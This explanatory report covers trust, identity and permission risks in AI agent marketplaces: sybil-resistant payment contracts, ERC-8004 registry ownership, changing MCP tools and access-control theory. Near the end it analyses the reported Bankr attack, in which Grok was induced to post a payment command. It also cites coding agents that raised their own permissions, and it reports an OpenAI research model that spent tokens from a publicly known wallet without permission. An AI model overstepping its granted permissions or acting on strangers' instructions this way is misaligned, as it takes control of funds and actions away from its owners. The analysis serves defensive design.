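4. The buyer gives feedback. Positive feedback releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the amount paid. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity. Negative feedback destroys it.
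5. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, anyone can have the contract treat the payment as neutral.

Suppose two honest agents, A and C, each have a link of capacity 10 to an attacker, B, and no other link leads to B's accounts. B creates four fake sellers and gives them links of 1,000 to one another. Any payment from an honest buyer to one of these sellers must still cross one of the two links of 10. Once payments worth 20 are awaiting feedback, the contract refuses the next one, so honest buyers can have at most 20 at risk, however many fake sellers B creates. The contract must reserve capacity for each pending payment, because otherwise several buyers could rely on the same 10 at once.

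The seller receives the payment immediately, and AgentValve does not refund it. Negative feedback only prevents further losses over the same links. The limit of 20 restricts how much the attacker can take at one time, not in total. If cheated buyers don't notice before the deadline, the capacity is restored and B can take another 20.

B can also raise the limit by doing honest work. Ten satisfied customers who pay 5 each would add 50, allowing B to cheat for 70 in total. This is better than the earlier example, in which $50 of honest work made $1,200 of theft possible, but cheating can still be profitable if the honest work costs little to provide.

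To test the limit, the researchers built a network of 1,055 agent owners from Ethereum transfers between January and August 2026. They marked some regions as hostile and added up to 10,000 fake identities. Under AgentValve, the amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the cut. Under two comparison rules based on total feedback, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The researchers had set up the comparison rules to behave this way, and the result for AgentValve follows from its proof. The test therefore confirms that the software does what the theory predicts, but it doesn't show how attackers or buyers would behave in a real market.

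Malicious buyers can also destroy capacity by leaving negative feedback on honest sellers, which removes capacity along the path between them. To get a link into the honest part of the network, they must first buy something from an honest seller. If paths can have up to ten links, each dollar they pay can destroy at most $9 of capacity between honest agents. They can also tie up capacity by withholding feedback until the deadline and then paying again. Zhang and colleagues have no complete solution to this problem.

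Repeat customers usually pay over one direct link, for which the contract's fee on Ethereum is about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times the fee for an ordinary token transfer. A path of eight links costs $0.11 to $0.56 at the same prices, and feedback adds a few cents. These fees are reasonable for a $50 job but several times the median x402 payment, so AgentValve would need a much cheaper blockchain to protect small purchases.

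The present network may also be too sparse. Only 1.8% of the possible buyer–seller pairs in the Ethereum data had any path between them. In a sample of 100 requests between connected pairs, 44 had too little capacity for the payment, and the most generous settings tested allowed only half of the 100. Similar settings allowed almost all requests in denser artificial networks. The Ethereum network was also fragile, since removing its most important link cut off 11.8% of the connected pairs.

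The proofs assume that the TrustRoots are honest, and somebody has to choose them and decide how much capacity they start with. This is much less work than certifying every participant, but it still gives a few people power over who can enter the market.

### What honest newcomers pay

All these methods make life harder for new sellers, and Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explain why. In their model, players are repeatedly paired at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They see the history attached to each other's names, but anyone can take a new name for free. A few players leave and join in each round, and players occasionally make mistakes. If newcomers were treated as well as players with clean records, a cheat could change names and lose nothing. Friedman and Resnick showed that no stable arrangement does substantially better than one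 in which newcomers must accept bad treatment until they earn a record.

If a seller can gain $200 by cheating once, starting again under a new identity must cost at least $200 to deter cheating. Honest newcomers face the same cost because nobody can yet tell them apart from returning cheats.

| Method | What it costs an attacker | What it costs an honest newcomer | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
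| Payment-backed scores | Real spending at sellers the buyer uses | No score until a suitable customer buys | Good work on small jobs, then theft |
| Warrants and escrow | The deposit, if a buyer proves the fraud | Money locked up for every sale | Fraud that is hard to prove |
| AgentValve | A fee, or honest sales, for new capacity | A fee before the first sale, or a link from somebody | Repeated fraud that buyers do not notice |

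AgentValve makes the entry cost explicit by letting a new seller pay a non-refundable fee for a link of the same value from a TrustRoot, if the TrustRoot has capacity left. A seller who wants to accept a first job worth $50 must therefore pay $50. It can reuse that capacity after each satisfied customer, so at a 20% profit margin it needs five such jobs to earn the fee back. It could instead pay $5 and start with small jobs. An attacker who opens ten accounts must pay ten fees, so using several accounts brings no advantage.

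Friedman and Resnick also suggested giving each person a single pseudonym that they could not replace after cheating. Newcomers would then need no fee or probation, because a clean record would mean that the person had never cheated. But this requires an issuer that can recognise people who apply twice. Because one person may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents, the pseudonym would also have to belong to the owner, so one agent's fraud would count against all the others.

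## Registry entries that decide who an agent is and what it can reach

A good reputation helps a buyer only if it belongs to the agent that will do the work. Registries are meant to link the two by recording the owner, payment address and server for each agent name. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, its endpoint (the internet address where it accepts requests), its model or software version, its wallet's authority, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. If these can change separately, a buyer may rely on an old record and send money or documents to a different agent.

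Strangers can post ratings, but they cannot normally edit someone else's registry entry, so the risk to a buyer comes from the people entitled to edit it. If a company lets its purchasing agent use whatever service a registry lists for agent 4021, the owner of agent 4021 decides where the purchasing agent sends its requests. That owner can change the destination or sell the entry without asking the company.

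### The ERC-8004 Identity Registry

In the ERC-8004 Identity Registry, each agent is an NFT with its own number. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) explains that anyone can register an agent with a single transaction that creates the NFT in their wallet. The registry also stores the address of a registration file, which lists the agent's name, description and services.

| Field | Who can change it | What the registry checks |
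|---|---|---|
| Agent's number | Nobody | That no other agent in the registry has it |
| Owner | The current owner, or someone the owner has approved, by transferring the NFT | That the sender may transfer it |
| Address of the registration file | The owner or an approved operator | Nothing about the file |
| Name, description and endpoints | Whoever can edit the file | Nothing |
| Links to entries on other blockchains | Whoever can edit the file | Nothing |
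| Payment address | The owner, with a signature from the new wallet | That the new wallet agreed |
| Other stored details, such as a capability flag | The owner | Nothing about their truth |

The rule about operators appears in Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the source code of a toolkit for the registry. The toolkit works with an upgradeable version of the contract, so the registry's administrators may also be able to change these rules.

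If an agent's registration file is on an ordinary web server, whoever runs the server can edit the file without leaving a trace in the registry, because its address stays the same. Quicknode recommends storage systems such as IPFS, where a file's address depends on its contents. Editing the file gives it a new address, so the owner must update the registry, and the blockchain keeps a record of every earlier address. Xiong and colleagues found that 27% of agents on Base, or nearly 14,000, used web-hosted files, while only 5% used IPFS. On BSC, 81% of agents had the whole file written into the registry entry, which also makes every change visible.

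*ERC-8172*, by Cyberpaisa, proposes a waiting period before a new file address takes effect. Without one, an agent that has passed a security check can immediately switch to a different endpoint. The delay would give buyers time to react, but it would not apply to edits to a file that stays at the same web address.

The payment address has stronger protection. An owner can change it only with a signature from the new wallet, which prevents them from claiming someone else's wallet. The old wallet does not have to sign, so a thief with the owner's key can still redirect payments to their own wallet.

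A buyer's agent may never check the protected payment address in the registry. Under x402, the seller's server supplies the payment address when it quotes a price, so anyone who can change the endpoint can redirect payments without changing the protected address. Buyers could compare the two addresses before paying, but a mismatch would not prove fraud because some honest sellers receive payments through escrow.

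Quicknode advises owners to keep the NFT in a secure wallet and give the running agent a separate one. An attacker who takes over the agent then cannot rewrite its registry entry. Registration initially records the same wallet as both owner and payment address, so an agent that registers itself can change its own entry until somebody moves the NFT to another wallet. The first draft by De Rossi and colleagues required the agent's own address to make every change.

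The registered owner may not be the agent's operator. Xiong and colleagues found that a contract belonging to the project UniAgent held 1,243 agent NFTs to link identities to assets. Platforms also register agents for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent NFTs on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Until such a platform hands over the NFT, it can change where the user's agent appears to be.

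### Checking a claimed name, website or second identity

An operator can claim in an agent's file that the agent runs on a well-known company's website. To let buyers check this, Cobo's *ERC-8004 On-Chain Identity Standard for AI Agents* recommends that the operator publish a small file on the website that names the registry and the agent's number. An impostor can copy the company's name into a registry entry but cannot put the matching file on the company's site. The check is optional and protects only buyers who look for the file.

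A similar check exists for names from the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which people use in place of long wallet addresses. Under a draft by premm.eth, raffy.eth and colleagues (2025), in *ENSIP-25*, it works in four steps:

1. The buyer reads the ENS name that the agent's registry entry claims.
2. The buyer's software builds a label from the registry's address and the agent's number.
3. It looks for a record with that label under the ENS name, which only the name's owner should be able to create.
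4. If the record exists and is not empty, the name's owner has confirmed the link.

The confirmation can go out of date. premm.eth and colleagues warn that the record may remain after the ENS name is transferred, so the new owner appears to vouch for an agent they have never heard of. If someone sells the agent but keeps the name, they still appear to vouch for the agent until they delete the record.

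In ERC-8107, the endorsement network described earlier, endorsements belong to ENS names. The Ethereum proposal acknowledges that a name's new owner inherits the trust others placed in it. Short expiry dates on endorsements limit how long the inherited trust lasts.

Links between an agent's entries on different blockchains are easier to fake. The registration file may list the agent's other identities, but the registry does not verify them. The owner of a new agent on Base could claim it is the same agent as a highly rated one on Ethereum. A buyer can partly check this by seeing whether the Ethereum entry links back.

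*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would require a signature from the owner's key before linking two entries. But it derives each agent's number from the last seven decimal digits of an address, so once about 3,700 agents had registered, there would be an even chance that at least two shared a number. The contract therefore needs a reliable way to handle duplicates.

### How many entries lead to a service

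By 13 May 2026, people had registered 173,473 agents on the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied. Most of the entries did not list where a buyer could find a service.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file with at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

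The last row represents roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. The paper's abstract calls their endpoints "live", but the classification counts services declared in the file, and a declared endpoint may have stopped working or never worked. The percentages could also miss some working agents, because the researchers counted a file as valid only if its type field exactly matched the standard's identifier. On Base, 25% of agents had a retrievable file that failed this test.

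Many entries look like reserved names. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of the total. Registering a name before building the agent is legitimate, but a buyer's software needs to distinguish reserved names from working agents. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test for hiding inactive entries from search results.

A proposed verification standard published by Ethereum would also require checks that the endpoint responds, has a valid security certificate and is free of common vulnerabilities. These checks would remove dead entries and some careless operators, but would not identify a dishonest service that runs well. Ethereum's earlier draft of ERC-8004 states that the registry cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

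### What the buyer of an identity receives

Because an agent's identity is an ordinary NFT, its owner can sell it. Ratings and validation results refer to the agent's number, so they stay with the NFT when its owner changes.

| Item | What happens when the owner sells the NFT |
|---|---|
| Agent's number | Stays the same |
| Ratings and validation results | Stay with the number |
| Registration file | Stays in place until the new owner changes it |
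| Payment address | The contract clears it |
| Money in the agent's old wallet | Stays with whoever holds that wallet's keys |
| Model, software and server | Stay with the seller unless the parties arrange otherwise |
| Website and ENS name | Stay with their current holders |

Clearing the payment address stops the seller's wallet from acting for the agent. But until the new owner updates the file, its endpoints still lead to the seller's server, and a seller who hosts the file can keep editing it. The new owner can also give the agent a different service while keeping the old ratings.

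The sale also changes who may rate the agent. The contract bars the current owner and operators from rating it, so a seller who has given up both roles can apparently rate it from the same wallet. Any ratings the buyer wrote before the purchase remain in the record.

Quicknode says the designers rejected non-transferable tokens because there are legitimate reasons to transfer an agent, such as one company acquiring another and taking over its agents. The staff and software may then move with the NFT, so the old ratings remain informative. But a participant in the forum discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' proposal doubted that ratings would remain useful after a sale. He imagined buying a trading agent that had a perfect score and had earned 200%, then running it in a different market and earning 20% or losing money. His objection applies even to an honest sale, because the score partly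 reflects conditions that don't transfer with the agent.

The value of an old identity to a cheat is easier to calculate. In the earlier example, a seller with 50 perfect ratings could steal $1,200 before its average fell below 90. Somebody who bought that identity could do the same, so it would be worth up to $1,200 to them even if they did not intend to run the service. False ratings cost only a few cents or less each, but a purchased record may contain reviews from real customers, which will pass filters for fake reviewers.

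A buyer's software can look up the date of the last transfer and give less weight to ratings from before it. It would need exceptions for platforms such as Nookplot, which use transfers to deliver new agents to their first users. TAP makes its identity token non-transferable, which prevents an ordinary sale, but an owner could still sell the private key of the wallet that holds the token. Anyone buying the key would have reason to pay less for it, since the seller might keep a copy.

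### Tokens that carry control of an agent or its money

Ethereum's draft standard *ERC-8217* binds an agent's registry entry to another NFT, such as a character from an art collection. Whoever holds that NFT controls the entry. Selling it passes control to the buyer, but the owner recorded in the ERC-8004 registry does not change. Software that looks only for transfers in the registry would miss the sale.

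ERC-8004 clears the payment address when the agent's ERC-8004 NFT is transferred, but a sale under ERC-8217 doesn't transfer that NFT. The seller's payment address could remain in place unless the binding contract clears it or the new holder replaces it. The ERC-8217 draft leaves the contract's authorisation rules to its developer, so a buyer would have to read the code to find out whether either can happen.

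Ethereum's ERC-6551 gives an NFT an account that can hold money and sign transactions. By default, whoever holds the NFT controls the account, so selling the NFT gives the buyer that control. If an agent's wallet were such an account, controlled by the agent's ERC-8004 identity NFT, one sale would transfer the agent's name, ratings and money together.

Someone who buys an NFT for the assets in its account faces two risks. The seller may empty the account just before the sale. The buyer can detect this because the standard includes a value that should change whenever the account's state does. The account may also have given someone permission to spend its tokens, and that permission continues after the sale because the account's address stays the same.

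Strangers can also widen an agent's authority through ERC-6551. If someone sends the agent's wallet an NFT that has an account, the wallet can normally act for that account too. The added authority covers only the assets attached to the NFT, so the agent's owner usually has little to lose.

An agent's own data can also transfer with a token. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an NFT that comes with the agent's encrypted model, memory and character. A transfer requires proof that someone has re-encrypted the data for the recipient. The recipient or a delegate must also sign to confirm that the data is available, so a stranger cannot force the agent on someone. The owner can also let another person use the agent without owning it or reading its data.

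That last feature depends on a "Sealed Executor", a system that checks who is asking and runs the agent privately. Wu and colleagues leave its design outside the standard, so the registry can list the permitted users, but another system has to enforce the list. The seller also keeps anything they read or copied before re-encryption.

| Standard | What the token's holder controls | What a transfer changes | What the seller may retain |
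|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | The agent's registry entry | The owner, and the payment address is cleared | The software, server and money |
| ERC-8217 | A registry entry bound to another NFT | Control of the entry, but not its recorded owner | The same, and possibly the payment address |
| ERC-6551 | An account and its assets | Who can act for the account | Spending permissions granted before the sale |
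| ERC-7857 | The agent's private data | Who can decrypt the data | Copies made before the sale |

### Tools that change after the owner approves them

Registries also list the tools an agent can use. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's software gets a list of tools from a server, with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. If the list changes, the server can notify the software, which can fetch it again. If the owner approved the server as a whole, new tools may become available to the agent without further approval.

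Suppose an owner connects an agent to a calendar server and gives the server a key that can read, add and delete appointments. At first the server offers only one tool, which reads appointments. If the server's publisher later adds a tool that deletes them, the agent can delete appointments even though the owner has changed nothing. In the earlier notation, the publisher has added an action to D(s). If the owner had supplied a read-only key, the new tool would have failed.

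An ERC-8004 registration file may list an MCP server among an agent's services, which adds another party who can make such a change. The server's publisher can alter its tools, and whoever controls the file can replace the server. Skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for particular tasks, create the same problem if they update automatically.

A publisher can also change what a tool does without changing its listing. The package postmark-mcp, on the public software registry npm, let agents send email through the Postmark service. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that the first 15 versions had worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. The publisher later deleted it from npm, but this did not remove copies already installed.

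Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, but it based this on download numbers and an assumption about how many users were active. The case is good evidence that a publisher can turn a trusted tool against its users, but weaker evidence about new functions appearing in a tool list, because the agent had the same email tool before and after the update. An owner who reviewed only the tool's name and description would not have noticed the change, so approval offers little protection unless it covers a fixed version of the code.

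### Directory attributes that grant access

Organisations had this problem long before agents had NFTs. In 2014 the US standards agency NIST set out attribute-based access control in Special Publication 800-162. Under this approach, the rules for access can refer to attributes of the user, the resource and the circumstances. In the earlier hospital example, a clerk who changes a nurse's department to "cardiology" gives the nurse access to heart patients' records, perhaps without knowing that the rule exists.

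NIST's guide describes attribute authorities, the parties responsible for particular attributes. A personnel department might manage names, while a security office manages clearances. This works if the people who can edit an attribute are entitled to grant the access that depends on it. If a rule opens confidential files to anyone with a certain job title, everyone who can edit job titles can grant access to those files.

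In Tenable's attack on dynamic groups in Microsoft Entra, for example, the guest could join a group because the organisation's membership rule relied on an attribute that the guest's home directory supplied. The same problem arises if a rule relies on an attribute that ordinary employees can edit in their own profiles. Rules are safer when they use attributes that only the organisation's administrators or personnel system can set.

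Microsoft doesn't let administrative roles be assigned to dynamic groups, because automatic membership could give a role to an unwanted account. Its documentation also shows how to keep guests out of an all-staff group by requiring the user type "Member". Agent users have that type too, so this rule will still admit them.

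## Who can change an agent's permissions

The people who can change an agent's permissions are often not listed as its administrators. A clerk who edits a directory, a stranger with a spare membership token and a programmer who updates a tool may all have this power. Some change a record, while others change the rule that grants permissions based on that record.

| Party | What they can change | How | Does the owner find out? | Can the owner undo it? |
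|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Grants, limits and their own records | Settings or a signed transaction | Yes | Yes, except for actions the agent has already taken |
| Controller of the linked login | Whatever the login allows, which at Bankr includes the wallet | Logging in or posting | Only if the service sends alerts | Only after recovering the login |
| Platform operator | Access rules, tools and default limits | A software update or new terms | Only if the operator announces it | No, but the owner can leave |
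| Token issuer | Who holds a membership token | Minting, or burning if the design allows it | The ledger shows it but sends no notice | Depends on the token standard |
| Any token sender | The wallet's balances | An ordinary transfer | The ledger shows it but sends no notice | Usually, by sending the token away |
| Reviewers | The reputation score | Posting a rating | The registry shows it but sends no notice | No, though the owner can reply |
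| Registry and directory administrators | Listings, endorsements and attributes | Editing an entry or denying an agent | Depends on the registry | Usually only by asking them |
| Holders of contract upgrade keys | Potentially every record and rule in the contract | Replacing the contract's code | The ledger shows the upgrade but sends no notice | No |
| Tool publishers | Which tools the agent has and what they do | Publishing an update | The agent's software may get a notice, but the owner may not | Yes, by disconnecting the tool |
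| Other agents | Ratings, and any settings files they can reach | Posting feedback or editing a file | Rarely | Settings yes, ratings no |
| The agent itself | Its own settings, and any record its keys can sign for | Editing a file or signing a transaction | Only from logs or the agent's own report | Settings yes, payments no |

Public ledgers record many of these changes, but an owner will learn of them only by checking the ledger or running software that does. An owner may be able to end a permission by sending away the unwanted membership token that gave it, but this does not recover money the agent has already paid out.

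Platform operators and holders of upgrade keys can widen an agent's authority without touching its account. Bankr did this by accident when it omitted its block on Grok's replies from a rewrite.

Owners can also unintentionally let others change an agent's permissions. De Rossi and colleagues' ERC-8004 registry lets an agent's owner appoint operators to manage the agent. It uses the standard NFT approval system, which does not separate permission to edit from permission to transfer. A company that approves a contractor to update an agent's registration file therefore also lets the contractor transfer the agent to someone else. If the company uses the general form of approval, the contractor can transfer every agent the company holds in that registry.

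### Who can upgrade the ERC-8004 contracts

Mantlescan, a public viewer for the Mantle blockchain, shows that the Identity Registry there is a proxy. A proxy is a small contract that keeps the records at a fixed address and passes every call to a second contract, which contains the rules. Anyone who can point the proxy to a different contract can change the rules without changing the registry's address or the agents' numbers.

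QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) lists the same Identity Registry address on Ethereum, Base, BNB Chain, Avalanche and Mantle. Each address depends on the code that created the contract, so the registries all started as the same proxy. But each proxy stores its own pointer to the rules, so an upgrade on Base would not change the registry on Ethereum. Two entries for one agent could therefore end up under different rules.

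It is unclear who can make such an upgrade. The proxy has no function for changing the pointer, so the second contract must contain the upgrade function and the check on who may use it. Without that function, nobody could change the rules. In the forum thread on the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant asked who would decide on upgrades to a single shared registry. In mid-2026 another participant, who was building on the Base registry, still had to address questions to "whoever deployed" it. Upgrades might need one person's key, several people's signatures or a vote.

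The ledger can answer much of this. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) gives a checklist for bridges, the contracts that move assets between blockchains, and the same checks suit a registry:

1. Read the contract's recorded owner and its administrator setting.
2. Find out whether that address is a single key, a shared wallet that needs several signatures, or an organisation that votes. If there are several ways to make an upgrade, judge the contract by the weakest.
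3. Look for an enforced delay before upgrades take effect, and for anyone who can skip it. A contract that a single key owns directly has no delay.
4. Watch for changes to the owner, the signers or the number of signatures.

The second check may require information that isn't on the ledger. A wallet that requires three of five signatures offers little protection if one person holds three of the keys, and the addresses alone won't show that.

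An upgrade to the ERC-8004 registry's code could move an agent to another owner or replace its payment address without the new wallet's signature. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026), which sets out requirements for a different kind of registry, rules out upgradeable proxies because new code could change the records in ways the protocol never defined.

The Ethereum Name Service gave up a power of this kind. Its voting organisation had been able to upgrade the Name Wrapper, a contract that holds people's names. In a proposal to remove this power, nick.eth argued that a malicious voting organisation could use an upgrade to seize names without their owners' consent. The proposal passed. The decision was easy because a planned new version of the service had made the upgrade mechanism unnecessary.

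ERC-8004, the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, has more need for upgrades because its parts are still not fully compatible. A participant on the standard's forum wanted to add a Validation Registry on Base, but the reference version called a function that the live Identity Registry did not have. In July 2026 the participant deployed a modified version, at an estimated cost of about 4 cents, and did not claim it was official. Anyone can therefore start a registry, but it affects an agent's permissions only if a relying party decides to use it.

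### The access matrix and the safety question

A list of the parties who can change an agent's permissions does not show what they could do together. For example, one person might be able to add an agent to a group, and another might be able to give that group access to payments. Together they could give the agent access to payments, which neither could do alone.

Computer scientists study this problem with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (anyone or anything that can act) and a column for each object it can act on. Each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. In the model by Harrison and colleagues, a system consists of a matrix and a fixed list of commands for changing it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a series of operations that can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects.

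In one example, Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner. One command lets a file's owner give anyone the right to read it, so Sam can enter "read" in Joe's cell. Joe cannot pass this right to a friend, because only the owner can use the command.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a particular right in a cell that lacked it. Taken literally, the answer for Data is yes, because Sam can share the file whenever he likes. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the person who plans to give the right and anyone that person trusts not to pass it on. For an agent, this means leaving out its owner and asking whether everyone else could give the agent a right that the owner withheld.

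Whether an agent is found to be safe depends on whom the owner trusts. If the owner leaves the platform operator out of the analysis, a finding that the agent is safe assumes that the operator will not change the rules.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the 1976 definition also counts some harmless changes as leaks. Suppose an agent may make transfers, and its owner suspends that right and later restores it. Restoring the right counts as a leak because the agent lacked it just beforehand. Tripunitara and Li prefer to ask whether a right can appear where it did not exist at the start, which they think is probably what Harrison and colleagues meant.

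### Why no algorithm can answer it for every system

To prove that the safety question is undecidable in general (that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system, starting matrix and right), Harrison and colleagues built a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
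2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. If the machine runs past the last cell, the command creates another subject.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state.

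An algorithm that answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any given machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved no algorithm can do. The same construction yields a single protection system for which no algorithm can answer the safety question for every starting matrix.

Tripunitara and Li proved that the safety problem remains undecidable even for one named subject, object and right, such as whether a particular agent can get the right to transfer from a particular wallet. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, safety is also undecidable in monotonic systems, where commands never delete or destroy anything.

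Algorithms do exist for more restricted systems:

| Type of system | Can an algorithm always answer? | How hard is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any access-matrix system | No | |
| Commands never delete or destroy | No | |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes | NP-complete when the commands are part of the question |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes | Complete for polynomial space |
| Take-grant system | Yes | Time proportional to the size of the system |
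| Role administration with fixed users and roles | Yes | The shortest route to a role can be exponentially long |

"NP-complete" means, roughly, that an attack is easy to check once somebody has found it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Harrison and colleagues note that an auditor who finds an attack can prove it by listing the steps, but that there is probably no similarly short proof of safety for every safe system. Their argument that the problem is NP-complete wrongly assumed that commands which delete rights could be ignored. Tripunitara and Li corrected the argument and confirmed the result.

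Systems limited to one operation per command are too simple for most purposes, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Systems that cannot create anything are more realistic, but checking them can be even harder. "Complete for polynomial space" means that the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the input.

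Anyone can create accounts on a blockchain, so the ban on creation doesn't describe blockchains exactly. The difference matters if new accounts can affect permissions, for instance through ratings, but much less if a permission depends on a single membership flag, because a thousand new accounts can do no more to the flag than one can.

### Take-grant systems and role administration

O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 whose security an algorithm can decide in linear time, so a system twice as large takes about twice as long to check. Researchers know it as the take-grant model. It represents subjects and objects as points, with arrows between them for rights. Two of these rights can move other rights around:

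- If A has the *take* right over B, A can copy for itself any right that B has.
- If A has the *grant* right over B, A can give B any right that A has.

Participants can also give up rights, and they can create new points with whatever rights over them they choose. If an agent has the take right over a calendar server, and the server has the right to delete appointments, the agent can get that right in one step.

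Rights can also move in the opposite direction. Suppose A has the take right over B and wants to give B the right to read a file:

1. B creates a new point, N, and gives itself the take and grant rights over it.
2. A takes the grant right over N from B.
3. A grants N the right to read the file.
4. B takes that right from N.

The direction of the take and grant arrows therefore doesn't matter when everyone cooperates. If every point can act, a point can get a right exactly when a chain of these arrows, in any direction, connects it to a point that already has that right. The check is quick because an algorithm only has to look for connections.

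The pessimistic assumption that B cooperates fully is reasonable for AI agents, because a hostile instruction may get an agent to take steps that its owner would refuse.

Many organisations assign permissions through roles, such as "reviewer" or "payment approver". Administrative rules set out who may give or remove each role, and a rule may require that the user already has one role or lacks another. With u users and r roles, there are at most 2^(ur) ways to assign the roles, so an algorithm can always find out whether a user can reach a role by trying them all. But ten users and ten roles already allow about 10³⁰ assignments, which is too many to check in practice.

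Checking only short sequences of changes isn't reliable either. Suppose a company numbers its roles from 1 to n. An administrator may add or remove role 1 at any time, but may add or remove a higher role k only while the user has role k − 1 and no role below k − 1. A user who starts with no roles gets role 3 in four changes: add role 1, add role 2, remove role 1, add role 3. Reaching role n takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ changes, or 524,288 for role 20. There is no shorter way, because the only other change possible at each step is to undo the last one.

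No sensible company would write these rules on purpose, but rules that several departments write separately can interact in unexpected ways. A user may be able to get a role even if an auditor finds no quick way to get it.

### Checking the Bankr arrangement rule by rule

An owner can often check a small platform by hand:

1. List the records that affect the agent's permissions and the parties who can change each one.
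2. Write down every rule that changes a record or turns one into a permission.
3. Leave out the owner and anyone else the owner trusts.
4. Apply every rule that the remaining parties can trigger, and repeat until no new rights appear.
5. Compare the result with what the owner granted.

If the rules check only whether rights are present, the owner can simplify the fourth step by ignoring deletions and treating all strangers as one account. The check may then raise a false alarm, but it will not miss an attack. Rules that count separate accounts, such as reviewers, need a different calculation.

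The theft from Grok's wallet provides an example. BeInCrypto gives the common version, in which the gift of a membership NFT enabled transfers. The NFT's role is disputed, so this is an analysis of the reported arrangement, not a finding about how Bankr's software worked. The arrangement comes down to four rules:

1. Bankr creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it and lets that account give the wallet commands.
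2. Anyone who holds a membership NFT can send it to any wallet.
3. If a wallet holds a membership NFT, the linked X account can transfer tokens out of the wallet.
4. Bankr treats a public reply from the linked account as a command if the reply tags @bankrbot.

At the start, Bankr has already created a wallet under rule 1. Grok's account can give the wallet commands but cannot make transfers, and the attacker holds a membership NFT.

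| | Attacker's rights over the NFT | Wallet's rights over the NFT | Grok's account's rights over the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | hold | none | command |
| After the attacker uses rule 2 | none | hold | command |
| After Bankr applies rule 3 | none | hold | command, transfer |

The attacker makes the wallet a member with one transfer, and neither Grok nor anyone at xAI has to act. The attacker then gets Grok to post a payment instruction, which Bankr carries out under rule 4. This step uses the new right without changing the matrix.

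The attacker never gets any right over the wallet, so an auditor who asked whether a stranger could acquire the right to transfer Grok's tokens would correctly answer no, but the tokens would still be at risk. If an agent takes instructions from strangers, the auditor also has to ask which rights the agent itself can acquire.

Removing any one of the four rules would have stopped the reported attack, but with different side effects:

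| Rule removed | Could an outsider still give Grok's account the transfer right? | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic wallets | No, because there would be no wallet | New users have to ask for one |
| 2. Free transfer of NFTs | Only the issuer could, by minting an NFT in the wallet | Members cannot sell or give away their NFTs |
| 3. Transfers for members | No | Membership no longer includes transfers |
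| 4. Commands by reply | Yes, but a reply could not use it | Nobody can trade by replying on X |

If Bankr removed rule 3, no sequence of gifts, mints or purchases, however long, could produce a transfer right, because no other rule creates one. Bankr could still offer members more messages or a better AI model. To allow transfers, it would need a new rule that lets an owner grant them directly, and an owner who used that rule would again be exposed to hostile instructions through rule 4.

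Bankr's documentation of June 2026 supports a different version, in which every user could make transfers but only members could give commands on X. Rule 3 would then create the right to give commands by reply instead of the right to transfer. The attacker's steps would be the same, and rule 3 would still be the one to remove. If the NFT had no effect, Grok's account could already make transfers by reply before the gift. The theft then needed only rule 4, and removing rule 3 would not have prevented it.

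### When an agent finds its own means

In the Bankr example, an outsider changes the agent's permissions, but agents can change permissions too. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, describes demonstrations in which coding agents could gain more permissions by altering their own or each other's settings.

An agent may also go beyond its permissions without changing them. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a case from 26 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. The task required test tokens to pay network fees, but the instructions gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens.

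The model first tried to get free test tokens from developer services. When that failed, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to public recovery phrases, sets of words that work as wallet passwords. One wallet held enough tokens. The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission to use the wallet. It decided that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then completed the task and charged the fees to that wallet.

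With the recovery phrase, the model could spend the tokens, but neither OpenAI nor the account holder had given it permission to. Nobody had sent it a membership token, raised its score or edited a registry entry. The test network accepted the payment because, like Ethereum itself, it checks only for a valid signature. Auditing the wallet would have revealed that anyone with the public phrase could spend from it, but listing everyone who could change the model's permissions would not have.

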